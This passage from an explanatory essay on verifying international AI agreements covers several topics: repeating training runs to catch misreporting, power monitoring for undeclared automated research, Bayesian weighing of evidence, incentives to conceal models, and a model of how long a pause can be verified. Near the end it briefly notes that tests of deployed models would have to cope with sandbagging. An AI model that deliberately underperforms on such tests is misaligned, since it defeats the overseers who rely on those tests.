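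Repeating a small sample of a training run may be enough to catch misreporting. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches of equal compute and the party has misreported a tenth of them. Repeating 20 chosen at random takes 2% of the original compute and has an 88% chance of including at least one false stretch. Even an honest party's results may not match exactly, because many chips add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which changes the rounding. Developers can avoid this, as Google DeepMind did when it trained Gemini 1 on fully deterministic infrastructure. Otherwise inspectors have to tolerate small differences, which a careful cheat could try to exploit.

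A successful repetition would show that the declared compute, code and data produced that stretch of the run, but not who wrote the code. A more useful check for automated research, proposed by Baker and colleagues, is to measure a data centre's power use and compare it with what its declared workloads should need. If training runs and service to paying customers account for all the measured power, the data centre is unlikely to be running a large undeclared workforce of AI researchers.

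Their methods are designed for workloads that use thousands of chips for several months, so a smaller group of agents could go undetected within the margin of error. Much of the equipment has not been built yet. They list trusted clusters, suitable sensors and tests for faked data among the open problems. They expect the technical checks to be open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner.

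A party might refuse any of these steps. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could then presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The presumption is fair when a party will not answer a question, but harsher when it declines to show its best method to a rival government. The accused party also has the difficult task of showing that something did not happen. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, discusses this as an "asymmetric burden of proof". Even extensive logs written by people cannot rule out another set of agents that the party left out.

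### Adding other evidence

A likelihood ratio (LR) is the chance of seeing some piece of evidence if the party is cheating, divided by the chance of seeing it if the party complies. When several pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

The test in the earlier example caught 90% of cheats and flagged 38% of compliant parties, so an alarm is 0.9 / 0.38 = 2.4 times as likely if the party is cheating. Suppose power readings also show a sharp rise in the compute used to run AI models internally, which is four times as likely if the party is cheating, and an employee then reports forbidden research, which is five times as likely. These last two ratios are invented. If the initial chance of cheating was 5%, the odds were 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 2.4 × 4 × 5 = 48 gives odds of 48 to 19, or a 72% chance of cheating.

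Without the alarm, the other two pieces of evidence would have raised the suspicion to only 51%, instead of 72%. So an alarm that justifies only asking a question on its own can matter a good deal alongside better evidence, though 72% is still just below the table's threshold for sanctions.

The multiplication overstates the case if one piece of evidence helped to produce another. The employee may have come forward only after reading about the alarm and concluding that AI agents must have built the new model, in which case the employee's report would add little to the evidence from the alarm.

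An unexplained gain and a distrusted compute declaration are not independent either, because a declaration that is too low creates a gap by itself. Suppose intelligence about missing chips is three times as likely if the party is violating the agreement in some way as it is if the party is complying. Multiplying that 3 by the gap's 2.4 would raise a 5% suspicion to 27%. But if the missing chips would have caused the gap, the gap adds no further evidence and the correct figure is 14%.

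Missing chips may even count in the party's favour on the narrower charge of automated research, because they offer another explanation for the gap. Inspectors should therefore settle the chip count first and then recalculate the gain. If a gap remains, they can treat it as further evidence of automated research.

### The incentive to hold models back

A developer that expects an inspection whenever its models improve quickly has a reason to release them late or make them look weaker. This applies to honest developers too, because an inspection would expose their secrets. Suppose an innocent developer has a 38% chance of triggering an inspection that would cost it 10 units, for an expected cost of 3.8. If it can avoid triggering the inspection by holding the model back for a few months, at a cost of only 3 units in lost sales, it will do so. Progress at compliant companies will then look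 slower than it is, and hiding a model will no longer be a sign of guilt because innocent developers do it too.

One remedy is to punish concealment separately. If inspectors had a 25% chance of discovering the delay and the penalty was 20 units, a developer that held the model back would lose 8 units on average and would do better to submit it. This requires a clear duty to submit models at a set point, for instance when a developer first uses them internally, because an ordinary delay for safety testing should not count as an offence.

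The rules could also reward early disclosure. A party that reported a large gain and its cause before the test could face only questions, while one that waited until the test flagged the gain could face a full inspection. A violator might prepare a false explanation in advance, so inspectors should still closely examine a random sample of these disclosures. Random inspections of parties with ordinary results would also help, because a developer could no longer rely on average results to avoid inspection.

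A violator might also spread its cheating over many small gains, each too ambiguous to punish. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter this. But if most such gains have innocent explanations, partial penalties would mostly fall on innocent parties. They make more sense for repeated failures to keep records or answer questions, which a compliant party can avoid.

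### The time left to respond

The time available for an investigation may shrink as the number of chips grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI systems but keep adding compute. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, and catches up in 12 months. Compute doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

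In the model, monitoring has to be good enough to deter a secret advance and cheap enough for both countries to accept. If w is the number of months available to respond and m is the average number of findings that monitoring would produce per month of cheating, cooperation is supportable when

0.383 / w ≤ m ≤ 0.0556

The number 0.383 measures how tempting it is to cheat. The upper limit is what each country gains from cooperating divided by the cost of monitoring. The two limits meet when w is 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that after month 18.9. Other assumptions move the date:

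| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Responding takes one month | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

Month 31.8 is where the model stops applying, because the rest of the planned 36-month pause is then shorter than the catch-up time.

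These dates are not forecasts. Gan assumed how much each country values cooperating or cheating and how much monitoring costs, and took the follower's lag and first catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model also leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which could make countries less willing to pay for monitoring. The general point is more robust than the dates because catch-up time falls whenever compute grows during a pause.

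A trajectory test is slow compared with this window. With a limit of 5.7 points, the running-total test took 11 months on average to detect a doubled rate, an excess of 14 points a year. A party that resumed ordinary frontier progress during a complete pause would show the same excess. If it resumed at the start of the pause, the alarm would come on average one month before the follower caught up. If it resumed two years in, the alarm would come on average five months after the follower caught up.

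However, in the model, a 32% chance of a finding within the window is enough to make cheating unattractive, even though most attempts would still succeed. A rough calculation suggests that, at five models a year, the trajectory test would raise an alarm within 12 months well over half the time, but within 5.7 months only about a quarter of the time. The test might therefore deter a violation early in a pause but later fall a little short of the 32% needed.

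Even this overstates how well the test would work, because a country that secretly resumed work would be very unlikely to submit the resulting models for testing. Gan also assumes that every finding is true, so nobody has to investigate before responding, but a trajectory alarm is only a reason to investigate. If the investigation took two months, cooperation could be sustained for eight fewer months.

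The model's payoffs show why a country should not skip the investigation. If its rival is cheating, it gets 0.6 by waiting and 1.0 by resuming development. If the alarm is false and both countries resume, each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 from continued cooperation. Resuming is worthwhile only if the chance of a real violation exceeds 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.4), or 79%. Inspectors could save time by taking several of the four steps at once, but an innocent party would then expose secrets it might have kept by giving a simple answer.

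### What the two countries would have to prepare

With so little time, the trusted cluster and the rules on secrecy would have to exist before the alarm. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, discusses this kind of preparation. It argues that verification can give countries more confidence that others are keeping shared safety commitments, and that it could widen the scope for cooperation between China and the United States. The paper discusses how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete claims that others can check, and divides the methods of checking into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which it treats as complementary. Interviews and records would presumably count as oversight-based.

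Shih and colleagues do not present any of these mechanisms, which vary in maturity, as ready for a treaty. They think arrangements acceptable to both countries will need further research, testing and work with public authorities and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust.

Capability trajectories are difficult to turn into checkable claims. "Our models improved no faster than expected" is hard to check because the parties can argue indefinitely about what to expect. Narrower claims are easier. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a developer of verification tools, includes one such claim, that the model running on certain chips (for example, for internal AI research) is a specific model that has passed agreed tests. If those tests could exclude models capable of doing research, the claim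 would bear much more directly on a ban on automated research than any score does, though the tests would have to cope with sandbagging.

IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together to build technical capacity for verification. They could start by repeating a training run for a small open model whose code and data are already public. This would show them how closely an honest repetition matches the original, without risking any secrets.
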